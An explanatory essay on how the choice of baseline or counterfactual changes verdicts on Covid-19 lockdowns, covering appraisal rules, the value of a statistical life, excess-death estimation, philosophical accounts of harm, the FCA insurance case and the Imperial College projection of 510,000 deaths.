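# Public health versus the economy: the "compared to what?" problem in judging pandemic policy

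## What does it mean to ask "compared to what?"

In 2020, as Covid-19 spread, governments in most countries closed businesses and schools, and many ordered people to stay at home. Politicians and commentators soon described these measures as a choice between public health and the economy. Researchers have since published many estimates of what the measures cost and how many lives they saved. Every estimate depends on the alternative the researchers compared the measures with, and people arguing about pandemic policy often had different alternatives in mind without saying so.

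In 2020 people said things like "Lockdown cost a tenth of the economy." In Britain the figure clearly came from the fall in output, which was roughly a tenth lower in 2020 than in 2019. But a speaker might also have meant a tenth less than Britain would have produced without the virus, or a tenth less than it would have produced with the virus but no order to stay at home. The first comparison needs only published statistics, the second needs a forecast, and the third needs a judgement about how worried people would have behaved without the order. Only the third isolates the effect of lockdown, and the claim is neither true nor false until the speaker says which comparison they mean.

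The alternative course of events against which someone measures a policy's effects is the baseline, or comparator. A counterfactual is what would have happened had something been done differently. Analysts can estimate a counterfactual but nobody can observe one. The two ideas overlap without being the same: last year's output can serve as a baseline, and it is a recorded fact. The incremental effect of a policy is the difference it makes relative to a stated baseline. For a policy with consequences for both health and output there are two such differences:

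effect on health = health under the policy − health under the baseline

effect on the economy = output under the policy − output under the baseline

An analyst has to measure the lives saved and the output lost against the same baseline. If the baselines differ, the two results together do not describe any choice that anyone faced.

### Before and after, with and without

A before-and-after comparison judges a policy against the period before it, while a with-and-without comparison judges it against what would have happened in the same period without it. In a hypothetical country, output was 100 in 2019 and 90 in 2020, when there was a lockdown. Covid-19 killed nobody there in 2019 and 50,000 people in 2020. Without the lockdown, output in 2020 would have been 93 and the disease would have killed 120,000. In the before-and-after comparison, the lockdown appears to have reduced output by 10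 units and caused 50,000 deaths. The with-and-without comparison shows that it reduced output by 3 units and prevented 70,000 deaths.

Hardly anyone would blame a lockdown for every death that occurred during it, because the virus is plainly the other cause. The virus also affected shops and airlines, but people more easily forget this when they judge what a lockdown did to output. A before-and-after comparison works well when nothing else important changes between the two dates, but in the spring of 2020 nearly everything did. The comparison is attractive because both numbers are in the official statistics, whereas the 93 and the 120,000 have to come from a model or from places that acted differently, and people can dispute them. Using these estimates can also increase the loss of output attributed to a policy. If output had been on course to reach 104 without the lockdown, the before-and-after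 figure of 10 would have been too low.

Governments have written this reasoning into their rules for ordinary decisions. In Britain, officials who propose significant public spending must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026). It calls the baseline "business as usual", meaning the outcome to expect if current arrangements continue and the proposal does not go ahead. *The Green Book* distinguishes this from doing nothing, because individuals and organisations go on pursuing their aims without new government action, and officials must allow for that. Outcomes that would have occurred anyway are "deadweight", and those that the intervention brings about are "additionality". For a restaurant in March 2020, the loss of customers who had already stopped coming out of caution is deadweight, and only the loss of those whom the closure order turned away counts as a cost of the order.

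HM Treasury also warns that overstating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look too attractive, while understating them makes it look too unattractive. Its guidance therefore asks officials to show each option's costs and benefits in absolute terms and to avoid setting business as usual to zero. A reader who sees only "minus 3" cannot tell whether output fell from 93 to 90 or from 100 to 97, and so cannot question whether the starting figure was reasonable.

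### The American rule and Demsetz's objection

The US counterpart is Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide for federal agencies on analysing proposed regulations. According to the policy website PolicyRisk, agencies must define a realistic baseline, meaning what would happen without the rule, given existing regulations and market trends. Under the original 2003 circular, the baseline should be the agency's best assessment. Where more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice would significantly change the results, agencies should consider measuring against each.

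The budget office issued a longer version of the circular in November 2023. In January 2025, Executive Order 14192 directed the office to revoke that version. The office did so the following month and reinstated the 2003 text, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. The 2003 version is therefore in force now, as it was in 2020.

The core rule survived both changes, and the disagreement was over details, including how to evaluate regulations that merely repeat what a statute already requires. An agency can compare such a rule with the world before the statute, which attributes to the rule everything the statute does, or with the world with the statute in place, which leaves only the agency's own choices to evaluate. Under the 2003 circular, agencies normally use the pre-statute baseline in these cases, and may add the other where they can separate out the parts they had discretion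 over. The 2023 revision, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared in draft with the older text, allowed agencies to use the post-statute baseline and advised them to concentrate on the discretionary parts. Even specialists with a written rule therefore have to decide what to count as already given. The circular also binds only federal agencies, so it did not require state governors, who issued the American stay-at-home orders, to name a baseline.

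A baseline can also fail because it is unattainable. The economist Harold Demsetz made this objection in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), which was aimed at his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow, according to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*. Demsetz complained that much policy economics compares an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one and concludes that the existing arrangement is inefficient. He called this the "nirvana approach" and preferred a "comparative institution approach", which chooses between real arrangements, all of them flawed. He named three fallacies to which the nirvana approach is prone, in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). The "grass is greener" fallacy is to assume that some other arrangement must do better because this one falls short. The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore what would have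 to be given up for the improvement. The "people could be different" fallacy is to fault an arrangement for the ordinary behavior of the people in it.

Demsetz allowed that an analyst may use an ideal as a yardstick, so long as the analyst compares every practical option with it and picks the closest.

His argument applies fairly directly to epidemics. The standard economic case for restrictions is that infected people who go out put others at risk without bearing all of the resulting harm, which economists call an externality. Voluntary caution will therefore fall short of the ideal amount, but it does not follow that a particular order from a particular government, with the compliance it would actually get, would come closer. The same objection applies to critics who compare a real lockdown with a country that shields all its elderly people perfectly while everyone else goes to work, because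 that alternative was not available either.

The mistake is easy to make even for someone who has named it. *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013) calls Demsetz's well-known article on the origins of private property a perfect example of the nirvana approach. Demsetz published that article two years before his attack on the approach.

### Spring 2020

China closed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later and described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. By then Italy had extended its stay-at-home order to the whole country, and Spain and France followed within a week. On 19 March California became the first US state to issue a stay-at-home order, and the British prime minister announced one on 23 March. Most other US states had done the same by early April. Many governments began to loosen their rules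 in late April and May.

"Restrictions" here means legally binding limits on movement, business or gathering, such as school and restaurant closures, caps on event size and border controls. "Lockdown" means one such restriction, a general stay-at-home order, though people in 2020 often used the word for all of them. "Voluntary response" means the precautions that people and firms took without an order. Orders and voluntary precautions began within weeks of each other and for the same reason, so a drop in restaurant bookings in March 2020 is not by itself evidence of which one caused it.

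The public framing formed almost as quickly. On 22 March President Trump wrote that the cure could not be allowed to be worse than the problem itself. Two days later Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, said that if Americans had to choose between public health and the economy, it was no contest. They disagreed about the answer, but both weighed health against the economy. The Conversation describes governments more generally as moving from the single aim of saving lives towards an implicit trade-off between health and economic activity as the pandemic went on. Yet governments had many options that differed by degree, including how strict to make stay-at-home rules and whether to open or close schools and borders. Whether there was actually a trade-off between health and output is a separate question that has to be settled by evidence.

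Economists' estimates of what a shutdown costs and saves depend on what would have happened without one. Chicago Booth Review's *Some Basic Economics of COVID-19 Policy* (2020), published on 27 April, estimated that an unrestricted pandemic infecting 60 percent of Americans would kill about 1.4 million people, a loss it valued at $6 trillion. It put the cost of a nationwide shutdown of "non-essential" activity at close to $7 trillion a year, or roughly $20 billion a day. On these figures, the shutdown costs more than it saves. But the article added that an unrestricted pandemic was implausible even without government action, because people have strong reasons to protect themselves. If so, a shutdown would prevent fewer than 1.4 million deaths. It would probably also cost less than $7 trillion, since some of the business it stopped would have stopped anyway. The two figures would not necessarily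 fall by the same amount. The article compared the problem to road safety, where neither unregulated driving nor closing every highway is a serious option and the useful work concerns speed limits and licences.

### The units of the argument

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. It is a flow, so "a tenth of the economy" means a tenth of one year's production, not of the country's factories and skills. The length of the period matters. British output in April 2020 was about a quarter below its February level, while output for the whole year fell by a tenth. GDP also omits much that people cared about in 2020, such as unpaid childcare, loneliness and the freedom to visit a relative. It reflects survival only through what living people produce and buy.

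A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health. Little and MacLennan (2026) explain in *Valuing Global Safety* that researchers usually ask people to describe their health on five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, and convert the answers into a weight, where 0 is equivalent to death and 1 is perfect health. Multiplying the weight by the number of years gives the QALYs, so a policy that gives two people an extra year each at a weight of 0.5 yields one QALY. The British government values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020/21 prices when it appraises policy, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025). NICE, the body that decides which treatments are worth funding in England's health service, uses a lower range, which rose in April 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000,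 according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. NICE applies this range to the additional cost of a new treatment divided by the additional QALYs, with existing care as the baseline for every decision. The US health department's central figure for 2026 is far higher, at $726,000 per QALY, according to Kearsley (2026) in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*. That figure assumes that future benefits are discounted at 3 percent a year, and it rises to $1,205,000 at 7 percent.

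The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money value of preventing one expected death, inferred from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to reduce the expected number of deaths among them by one over the next year. The VSL is the total they would pay, $10 million. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The US health department uses $14.1 million for 2026, within a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, and Kearsley derives the QALY value by dividing the VSL by the discounted QALYs that an average 40-year-old has left, about 19.5. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025 and $11.6 million for 2020. British officials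 use the term "value of a prevented fatality" and much smaller sums, so a policy could pass a cost-benefit test in the US but fail it in Britain, even with identical results. For a death at work, *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is mostly lost production and other financial costs.

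These are averages over whole populations, but Covid-19 killed mainly the old. The Chicago Booth Review estimate allowed for this by valuing 1.4 million deaths at $6 trillion, or about $4.3 million each, a third of the $13 million it cited as the usual American figure. Applying the full $13 million to every death would have given $18 trillion and made the shutdown look cheap. HM Treasury adds that its values for a prevented fatality and a QALY are not intended for emergencies or rescues. The British government did not use QALYs to decide its pandemic response, which The Conversation attributes to caution when so much about a threat is unknown.

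## How far does the verdict move when only the comparison changes?

Anyone who judges a lockdown can measure it against at least four baselines, and each of them suits a different question.

The most familiar comparison is with a normal year without the disease. It shows how much worse off a country was in 2020 because of the virus and everything people did about it, but like any before-and-after comparison, it cannot separate the effects of the virus from the effects of the response.

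The unmitigated scenario models an epidemic in which neither governments nor individuals change what they do, even when hospitals overflow. Comparing real events with this scenario gives the combined effect of all precautions, voluntary and mandatory. The scenario can help a health ministry plan for the worst case, but it is a poor test of a government order because real people would change their behaviour even without one.

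An analyst who wants to know what the lockdown orders themselves added needs to compare them with a scenario in which people responded only voluntarily. Someone who accepts that the government had to act, but doubts its choice of measures or timing, will instead compare the lockdown with a lighter or earlier policy.

### An invented country

Suppose a country normally produces £300bn a year, and everyone agrees on what would happen under each of four courses of action. "Targeted measures" here means a ban on large gatherings and extra protection for care homes, with no general stay-at-home order.

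| Course of action | Deaths from the disease | GDP lost, against a normal year | Cost of lockdown per death averted, against this course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 80,000 | 2% (£6bn) | £300,000 |
| Voluntary response only | 25,000 | 6% (£18bn) | £600,000 |
| Targeted measures | 14,000 | 7% (£21bn) | £1.5m |
| Lockdown | 10,000 | 9% (£27bn) | – |

The same lockdown has a different cost per death averted under each comparison. Compared with the unmitigated epidemic, it averts 70,000 deaths for an extra £21bn, or £300,000 each. Compared with voluntary response, it averts 15,000 deaths for an extra £9bn, or £600,000 each. Compared with targeted measures, it averts only 4,000 deaths for an extra £6bn, or £1.5m each.

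Whether any of these is a good price depends on the value of averting a death. *Coronavirus and the Economic Value of Human Life* (Jessop, 2020) cites studies in which the average Covid-19 death took away at least ten years of life. British officials value a QALY, or one year of life in full health, at £70,000, so ten such years are worth £700,000. This figure is only an illustration, since many of the people at risk were not in full health. At that value, the lockdown is well worth its cost compared with the unmitigated epidemic, barely worth it compared with voluntary response, and far too expensive compared with targeted measures.

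Compared with a normal year, the lockdown loses £27bn and 10,000 lives and averts no deaths, so it has no cost per death averted. Every other option in the table, including doing nothing, also averts no deaths by this comparison, so the comparison can't help the country choose between them.

Comparing the lockdown with an earlier one can also reverse the verdict. Suppose that if the same lockdown had begun a week sooner, 6,000 people would have died and the country would have lost 8 percent of GDP. Against that baseline, the actual lockdown cost £3bn more and led to 4,000 more deaths.

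The £600,000 figure also masks a large difference in cost per death averted between two steps. Moving from voluntary response to targeted measures costs £3bn and averts 11,000 deaths, at about £273,000 each. Going from there to a lockdown costs another £6bn and averts 4,000 more, at £1.5m each. Comparing the lockdown only with voluntary response credits it with preventing 11,000 deaths that targeted measures would also have prevented.

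One way round this is to put all four courses on a single scale. If each death is valued at £700,000 and added to the lost output, targeted measures cost the least at £30.8bn, followed by lockdown at £34bn, voluntary response at £35.5bn and the unmitigated epidemic at £62bn. Changing the baseline subtracts the same amount from every total, so the order stays the same. The choice of baseline therefore changes the verdict only when someone compares lockdown with a single alternative. The value placed on a life can still change the order, and above £1.5m per death lockdown costs the least.

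### Mixed baselines

Each figure so far uses a single baseline. The error of mixed baselines is measuring a policy's benefits against one alternative and its costs against another.

A critic of the lockdown might take its cost from the national accounts, which show output £27bn below a normal year, but count only the 15,000 deaths it averted beyond those that voluntary precautions would have averted. That gives £1.8m per death averted, three times the correct figure for a comparison with voluntary response, because the £27bn includes £18bn that the country would have lost without the lockdown.

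A defender of the order can make the opposite mistake by arguing that it cost only £9bn, because people would have stayed at home anyway, and that it saved 70,000 lives compared with letting the virus run. That gives about £129,000 per death averted. But the defender is crediting the order with preventing 55,000 deaths that voluntary caution would have prevented, and leaving out the £12bn cost of that caution.

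The critic's figure is fourteen times the defender's, although they agree on every fact about the country. The errors are hard to catch because each number is correct on its own. A reader has to check which comparison the writer used to calculate the cost and which one they used to calculate the benefit.

Jessop's briefing for the Institute of Economic Affairs in London includes a real example. In March 2020 the journalist Toby Young asked whether it was irresponsible to spend £350bn to prolong the lives of "a few hundred thousand mostly elderly people". Saving that many people assumes that the epidemic would otherwise have met little resistance. But Jessop points out that some of the cost to the public finances would have arisen without a lockdown, and that most of the £350bn consisted of loan guarantees. Young was therefore in effect comparing the benefit with something near the unmitigated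 scenario and the cost with a normal year. In the invented country, mixing those two comparisons raises the cost per death averted from £300,000 to about £386,000, a smaller distortion than the mixtures above produce.

Jessop also showed that people could conclude little from the death toll alone in June 2020. Britain had by then seen around 60,000 more deaths than usual. Most people would agree that the lockdown went too far if there would have been 65,000 without it, but would think it worthwhile if there would have been 500,000. He thought Britain could plausibly lose £250bn of GDP over 2020 and 2021 compared with its path before Covid-19, and that only some of this loss would be due to government measures.

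He added that if the lockdown had no additional effect on behaviour, and so none on the economy, it is hard to see why anyone needed it.

### Excess deaths

A death toll may seem to need no baseline, because officials can simply count the dead. But the count of Covid-19 deaths depends on how many people a country tests and how its doctors fill in death certificates. Researchers therefore often prefer excess deaths:

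excess deaths = deaths from all causes − deaths expected in normal conditions

*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021 at an estimated 14.83 million, 2.74 times the 5.42 million deaths that countries had reported as due to Covid-19. Excess deaths are the difference between total deaths and the number expected without the pandemic, which can only be forecast, not observed.

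Estimates of excess deaths can change a lot with the forecast, as Germany's did. In May 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths over the two years. By December its statisticians had cut this to 122,000. They also raised the figure for Sweden, which never issued a general stay-at-home order, from 11,300 to 13,400.

The German error came mainly from underestimating how many people would have died anyway. The statisticians had judged Germany's death records for 2016 to 2018 incomplete and scaled them up, which made 2019 look like a dip. They then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, which followed the dip down and kept falling into 2020 and 2021. This made expected deaths too low and excess deaths too high. When the statisticians used the unadjusted records and fitted a straight line instead, they estimated 122,000 excess deaths. For Sweden, they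 dropped an unnecessary adjustment to the 2019 figure and again used a straight line.

Ferenci (2023), in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*, tested common ways of forecasting expected deaths on simulated data, where he knew the right answer. Averaging earlier years did worst in almost all cases, because it ignores any trend. A straight line could do very well, but the result depended heavily on its starting year. The WHO's method did badly with its original settings and much better with a less flexible curve. Ferenci also cites another estimate of excess deaths in Germany, 85,123, from the World Mortality Dataset, so researchers have published figures of about 85,000, 122,000 and 195,000 for the same country over the same two years.

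The published margins of error did little to indicate how far the estimate could move. The WHO's first estimate for Germany had a 95 percent interval of 161,000 to 229,000, which does not overlap with the revised estimate's interval of 101,000 to 143,000. Each interval accounts for uncertainty within one model but not for the chance that the model is wrong. An expert quoted by Science Media Center Germany said readers should trust patterns on which all plausible models agree, such as the higher excess mortality in Eastern Europe, and not small gaps such as the one between Denmark and Sweden.

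Even a perfect estimate of excess deaths would use a normal year as its baseline, so it would combine deaths from the virus with deaths from disrupted hospital care, and subtract the influenza deaths that precautions prevented. A lower figure than a neighbour's would not by itself show that a country had the better policy. Msemburi and colleagues warn against judging policies by a ranking of countries, since age structure, population density and the variants in circulation also affect the result.

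### Did the closure order harm the restaurant owner?

A restaurant normally takes £10,000 a week. By mid-March 2020, worried customers have cut that to £3,000, and then the government orders the restaurant to close. Compared with what customers were choosing to do voluntarily, the order reduces the owner's takings by £3,000 a week. Now suppose the remaining customers were also about to cancel, so the dining room would have been empty without the order. The order then makes no difference to the takings, which raises the question of whether it harmed the owner.

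According to the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which applies the with-and-without comparison to one person, it did not. In the version that Hanna (2015) sets out in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur, meaning a situation otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. In the closest world without the closure order, the customers still stay away, so the person is no better off.

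A standard objection to the counterfactual account of harm is the preemption problem, which arises when something bad prevents something worse. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman retells a case devised by Alastair Norcross. A man in a rage chokes a philosopher, but without his training in anger management he would have torn the philosopher's arms off. The choking left the philosopher better off than he would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual account it did not harm him, although almost everyone thinks it did.

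A related difficulty arises when two causes operate at once. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) gives an example in which two people independently shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If only one of them had fired, he would still have died, so according to the account, neither shooting harmed him.

To solve this, Immerman changes the baseline and proposes that you harm someone if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing at all. If the angry man had done nothing, the philosopher would have been left in peace, so the choking was a harm. This does not help the restaurant owner, whose customers would still have stayed away if the government had done nothing. Immerman accepts such results when the worse alternative comes from someone else. For example, if I dislocate a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her out of the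 path of a drunk driver, I have not harmed her overall. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that the proposal fails when an agent does several things at once. Governments do this constantly. If a government closes restaurants and pays their staff on the same day, it is not obvious whether "doing nothing" removes the closure, the payments or both.

Other philosophers, following a suggestion by Derek Parfit, hold that events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. On this view, the two shootings jointly harmed the victim, and the closure order and the customers' caution jointly harmed the owner. This fits the sense that the owner suffered a real loss, but it does not assign any share of that loss to the order. Another problem arises in a case from Carlson and colleagues, where a man takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. Either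 pill alone would have cured him, and the two together give him mild heartburn. Each pill made him worse off, given that he took the other, so the leading version of the theory counts the pair as harmful. But the pair also left him much better off than taking neither pill would have, so it counts as beneficial too, and nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall.

A third group, the contrastivists, treats harm as relative to an alternative. On their view, the choking was harmful compared with leaving the philosopher alone but not compared with tearing his arms off, and there is no further fact about whether it was harmful. Immerman objects that this makes nearly every act harmful compared with some alternative. Giving a needy person $100, for example, would harm them compared with giving $200. This is a serious objection to a theory of what the word "harm" means, but it has much less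 force against an economist, who has to name an alternative anyway before giving a figure. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes limiting the comparison to relevant alternatives, which are determined by the question a situation raises.

Another option is to keep the original account unchanged. According to Carlson and colleagues, Björn Petersson does this because he thinks that harming someone essentially involves making a difference for the worse. His view is hard to accept in the choking case, but it seems right about the restaurant. Lifting the order would not have brought in any customers, so the owner would be wrong to blame it for the empty dining room.

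The philosopher Adam Wingårdh raises a newer objection that applies to ordinary cases as well as strange ones. In a paper summarised in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), he argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harm. If he is right, there may be no exact fact about how many diners would have come on a particular Friday. Analysts could still estimate a range for thousands of restaurants, which is all a policy study needs.

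### The insurance case

British courts had to settle a version of the restaurant question, with large sums at stake. Many businesses were insured against interruption, and in 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, brought a test case on behalf of policyholders. Some of the policies covered losses from orders that stopped a business from using its premises. Under almost all the policies, the insurer had to estimate what the business would have earned without the insured event by starting from the previous year's trading and adjusting it for trends.

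In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether those trends included the pandemic. The insurers relied on a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel that a hurricane had damaged. The court in that case had held that the policy did not cover losses the hotel would have suffered anyway because the city around it was in ruins. The Supreme Court overruled that decision and held that adjustments could reflect only circumstances unconnected with Covid-19. For a restaurant with this kind of cover, the starting point would therefore be £10,000 a week, even though the order itself took away only £3,000. The two judges who wrote the main judgment had earlier ruled the other way in the hotel case, one as an arbitrator and the other on appeal.

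In *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd*, Hamblen and Leggatt (2021) agreed that in the vast majority of cases, one event did not cause another if the second would have happened anyway. But they thought that this test sometimes fails. If twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough, no single person was necessary, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the crash. They held that whether one of many contributing events counts as a cause depends on the context of the question. Here the context was a contract, so the answer depended on the risk that the insurers had agreed to cover. The judgment therefore does not show that closure orders cost restaurants all their normal trade. An economist estimating the effect of those orders has a different question and should use the £3,000.

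### Choosing a baseline for decisions and for blame

When a government has yet to make a decision, the right baseline is the best feasible alternative. A normal year is not feasible because the virus has already arrived, and the unmitigated scenario is not feasible because the public will take precautions whatever the government does. Voluntary response is feasible, but a policy that improves on it may still be worse than another option. In the invented country, with a death valued at £700,000, lockdown is £1.5bn better than voluntary response but £3.2bn worse than targeted measures, so a minister who compared it only with voluntary response would wrongly choose lockdown.

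Much then depends on which policies count as feasible. If the country has too few tests and care workers to make targeted measures work, they drop out of the table, and lockdown becomes the best choice left. People who seem to disagree about the value of life may instead disagree about what a particular health service could have managed by the end of March. Feasibility also changes with time. Once a lockdown has lasted six weeks, the losses it has already caused are the same whatever the government does next, so only the effects of further weeks should count.

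This baseline also handles the choking case. The angry man could have left the philosopher alone, and when deciding what to do, he cannot treat his own worse impulse as a fixed fact. The government deciding whether to close restaurants is in a different position because it cannot make frightened customers come back. But the same standard would be too strict as a definition of harm. In another of Immerman's examples, someone cheers up a sad friend with kind words when they would otherwise have offered her a meal, which she would have enjoyed more. They did not choose the best option, but they did not harm her.

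Blame requires an earlier baseline. It compares what the people in charge did with what they could have done, given what they knew or should have known, including when they still had options that they later lost. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry used both baselines in consecutive sentences of her statement on its *Module 2 Report*. She said that the British governments "had no choice by then" when they ordered the lockdown of 23 March 2020, but that their own acts and omissions had put them in that position. These statements are consistent because on 23 March the alternative was to continue with weaker measures, and a lockdown on 16 March was no longer available. The inquiry also concluded that with earlier restrictions the lockdown "might have been shorter or not necessary at all" (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes*).

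The inquiry estimated that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that this figure comes from modelling done in 2021 and covers deaths up to 1 July 2020, and that the inquiry did not suggest the total for the whole pandemic would have been lower. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson have accused the inquiry of treating speculative modelling as established fact. They are right that the 23,000 avoided deaths were modelled rather than observed, but any estimate of what a policy achieved also relies on an outcome nobody observed.

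Even if the number is right, it measures the harm the delay caused, not how much ministers were at fault for it. Ministers did not have the 2021 model in March 2020. To blame them, a critic also has to show that the evidence they had by 16 March gave them good reason to act, and that they had the power to issue an order that week.

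## What would have happened if governments had not acted?

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published the best-known projection of the unmitigated scenario, in which about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain. The team used a large computer simulation, but anyone can get close to that number with a pocket calculator, because it depends mostly on how easily the virus spreads, what share of the population it infects and what fraction of infected people it kills.

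### A simple epidemic model

The simplest epidemic model divides a population into people who can still catch the disease, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered or died. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infectious person infects. R0 is its value at the start, when nobody is immune and everyone behaves normally. The Imperial team's central value for R0 was 2.4, with an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. One case therefore leads to 2.4 new cases after 6.5 days, nearly 6 after 13 days and about 14 after 20 days, so new infections double roughly every five days.

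Growth slows as infectious people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. If s is the share of the population still susceptible, then

R = R0 × s

With an R0 of 2.4, R falls to 1 when s reaches 42 percent. By then 58 percent of the population has caught the virus, and new infections start to decline. But many people are still infectious at that moment and go on infecting others, so the epidemic overshoots. In this model the share who eventually catch the virus, z, satisfies

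z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

which gives about 88 percent when R0 is 2.4.

### 510,000 deaths

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, used a more detailed simulation that they had adapted from earlier work on influenza. Their simulated people lived in households, went to schools and workplaces, and met others in the community, with about a third of transmission in each of these settings. The virus reached 81 percent of this population, somewhat less than the simple formula gives. From early Chinese data, the team estimated that 0.9 percent of infected people would die, ranging from 0.002 percent of children under ten to 9.3 percent of people over eighty. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so the rough calculation is:

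65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000 deaths

The team's own figure is 8 percent higher. Rounding in the fatality rate explains part of the difference, and the simulation also kept track of the ages of the people infected. (The simple model's 88 percent would give 514,000, but the close match is a coincidence.)

Uncertainty about how fast the virus spread made little difference to this total. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increased the toll from 410,000 to 550,000. The fatality rate mattered much more. The team gave it a 95 percent range of 0.4 to 1.4 percent, which gives about 210,000 to 740,000 deaths in the calculation above, but they did not include that uncertainty in their headline figure. They also left out the extra deaths that would follow once hospitals ran out of beds, although they expected demand for critical care to peak at more than thirty times the supply.

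The estimate of 510,000 deaths also assumed "the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Ferguson and his colleagues did not expect this scenario to occur. Three pages earlier, they had written that people were highly likely to change their behaviour significantly even if governments ordered nothing.

### When people respond to deaths

Spread evenly over four months, 510,000 deaths would be more than 4,000 a day. Britain had roughly 1,000 a day at the worst point in April 2020, and by then most people were willing to avoid crowded pubs without being told to.

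The simple model can include this caution. Let c be the share of their normal contacts that people keep up:

R = R0 × s × c

At the start, when everyone is susceptible, R falls to 1 if people cut their contacts to 42 percent of normal. If deaths rise past the level that makes people this cautious, R drops below 1 and deaths begin to fall. People then relax, and R rises again. Deaths therefore settle near that level and drift down slowly as immunity builds and people need less caution to hold R at 1.

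How many people die depends on how easily deaths alarm the public. Suppose that c = 1/(1 + D/H), where D is the number of deaths a day and H is the number at which people halve their contacts. For a country of 65 million with the Imperial team's R0 and fatality rate, and ignoring the initial rise, the results are:

| Daily deaths at which people halve their contacts | Daily deaths at the first plateau | Deaths in the first year |
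|---|---|---|
| 250 | 350 | 107,000 |
| 500 | 700 | 180,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 265,000 |
| People never respond | – | 514,000 |

These thresholds are invented, and a real epidemic would come in waves, because deaths come about three weeks after infection and a public that watches the death figures reacts late. Still, under ordinary assumptions about how cautious people are, the toll without any government action is between a fifth and a half of the unmitigated toll. Some of the reduction is permanent, because a slow epidemic does not overshoot and stops once 58 percent of people have been infected, with about 341,000 deaths. The rest is delay, which saves lives only if a vaccine or better treatment arrives in the meantime.

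Government action can still make a large difference. Voluntary caution tends to hold R near 1, because people relax when the danger recedes, and at that level hundreds of people keep dying every day. An order that held R at 0.7, only 0.3 lower, would cut daily infections by about 96 percent in two months and nearly end the wave.

Hospitals could also have run short of critical-care beds in an epidemic well below the unmitigated scenario. The Imperial team assumed that 4.4 percent of infected people would need a hospital bed, and that 30 percent of those would need about ten days in critical care. On those assumptions, at 700 deaths a day, patients would have needed about 10,000 critical-care beds, twice the roughly 5,000 that Great Britain could have provided in a surge. A minister who accepted the assumptions had a reason to act even if the estimate of 510,000 deaths was far too high.

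### How the scenario became a forecast

Readers could easily miss this condition, or remember the 510,000 deaths without it. The team printed the figure a page after the condition and labelled the unmitigated epidemic "Do nothing" in their charts and tables. That label suggests only that the government would not act, but the calculation also assumed that people would not change their behaviour. When Imperial College London announced the findings, it quoted Ferguson as offering "concrete estimates of the scale of the threat". He repeated the totals in interviews, and press coverage called the data "terrifying", according to *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*

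Other people's summaries soon left out part of the condition attached to the Imperial team's estimate of 510,000 deaths. *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, gave the figure as the toll "in the absence of control measures" and didn't mention individual behaviour. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a later paper critical of lockdowns, said the 510,000 deaths were predicted by mid-April. The Imperial team had expected critical care beds to run out in the second week of April, but thought the peak in daily deaths was about three months away.

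*Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* used the number as a baseline. It took 510,000 as its best estimate of deaths in an unmitigated epidemic and divided them among age groups to compare the disease with other causes of lost life. This use is legitimate if the reader remembers what "unmitigated" assumes. Subtracting the actual death toll from 510,000 and crediting the difference to lockdown ignores those assumptions.

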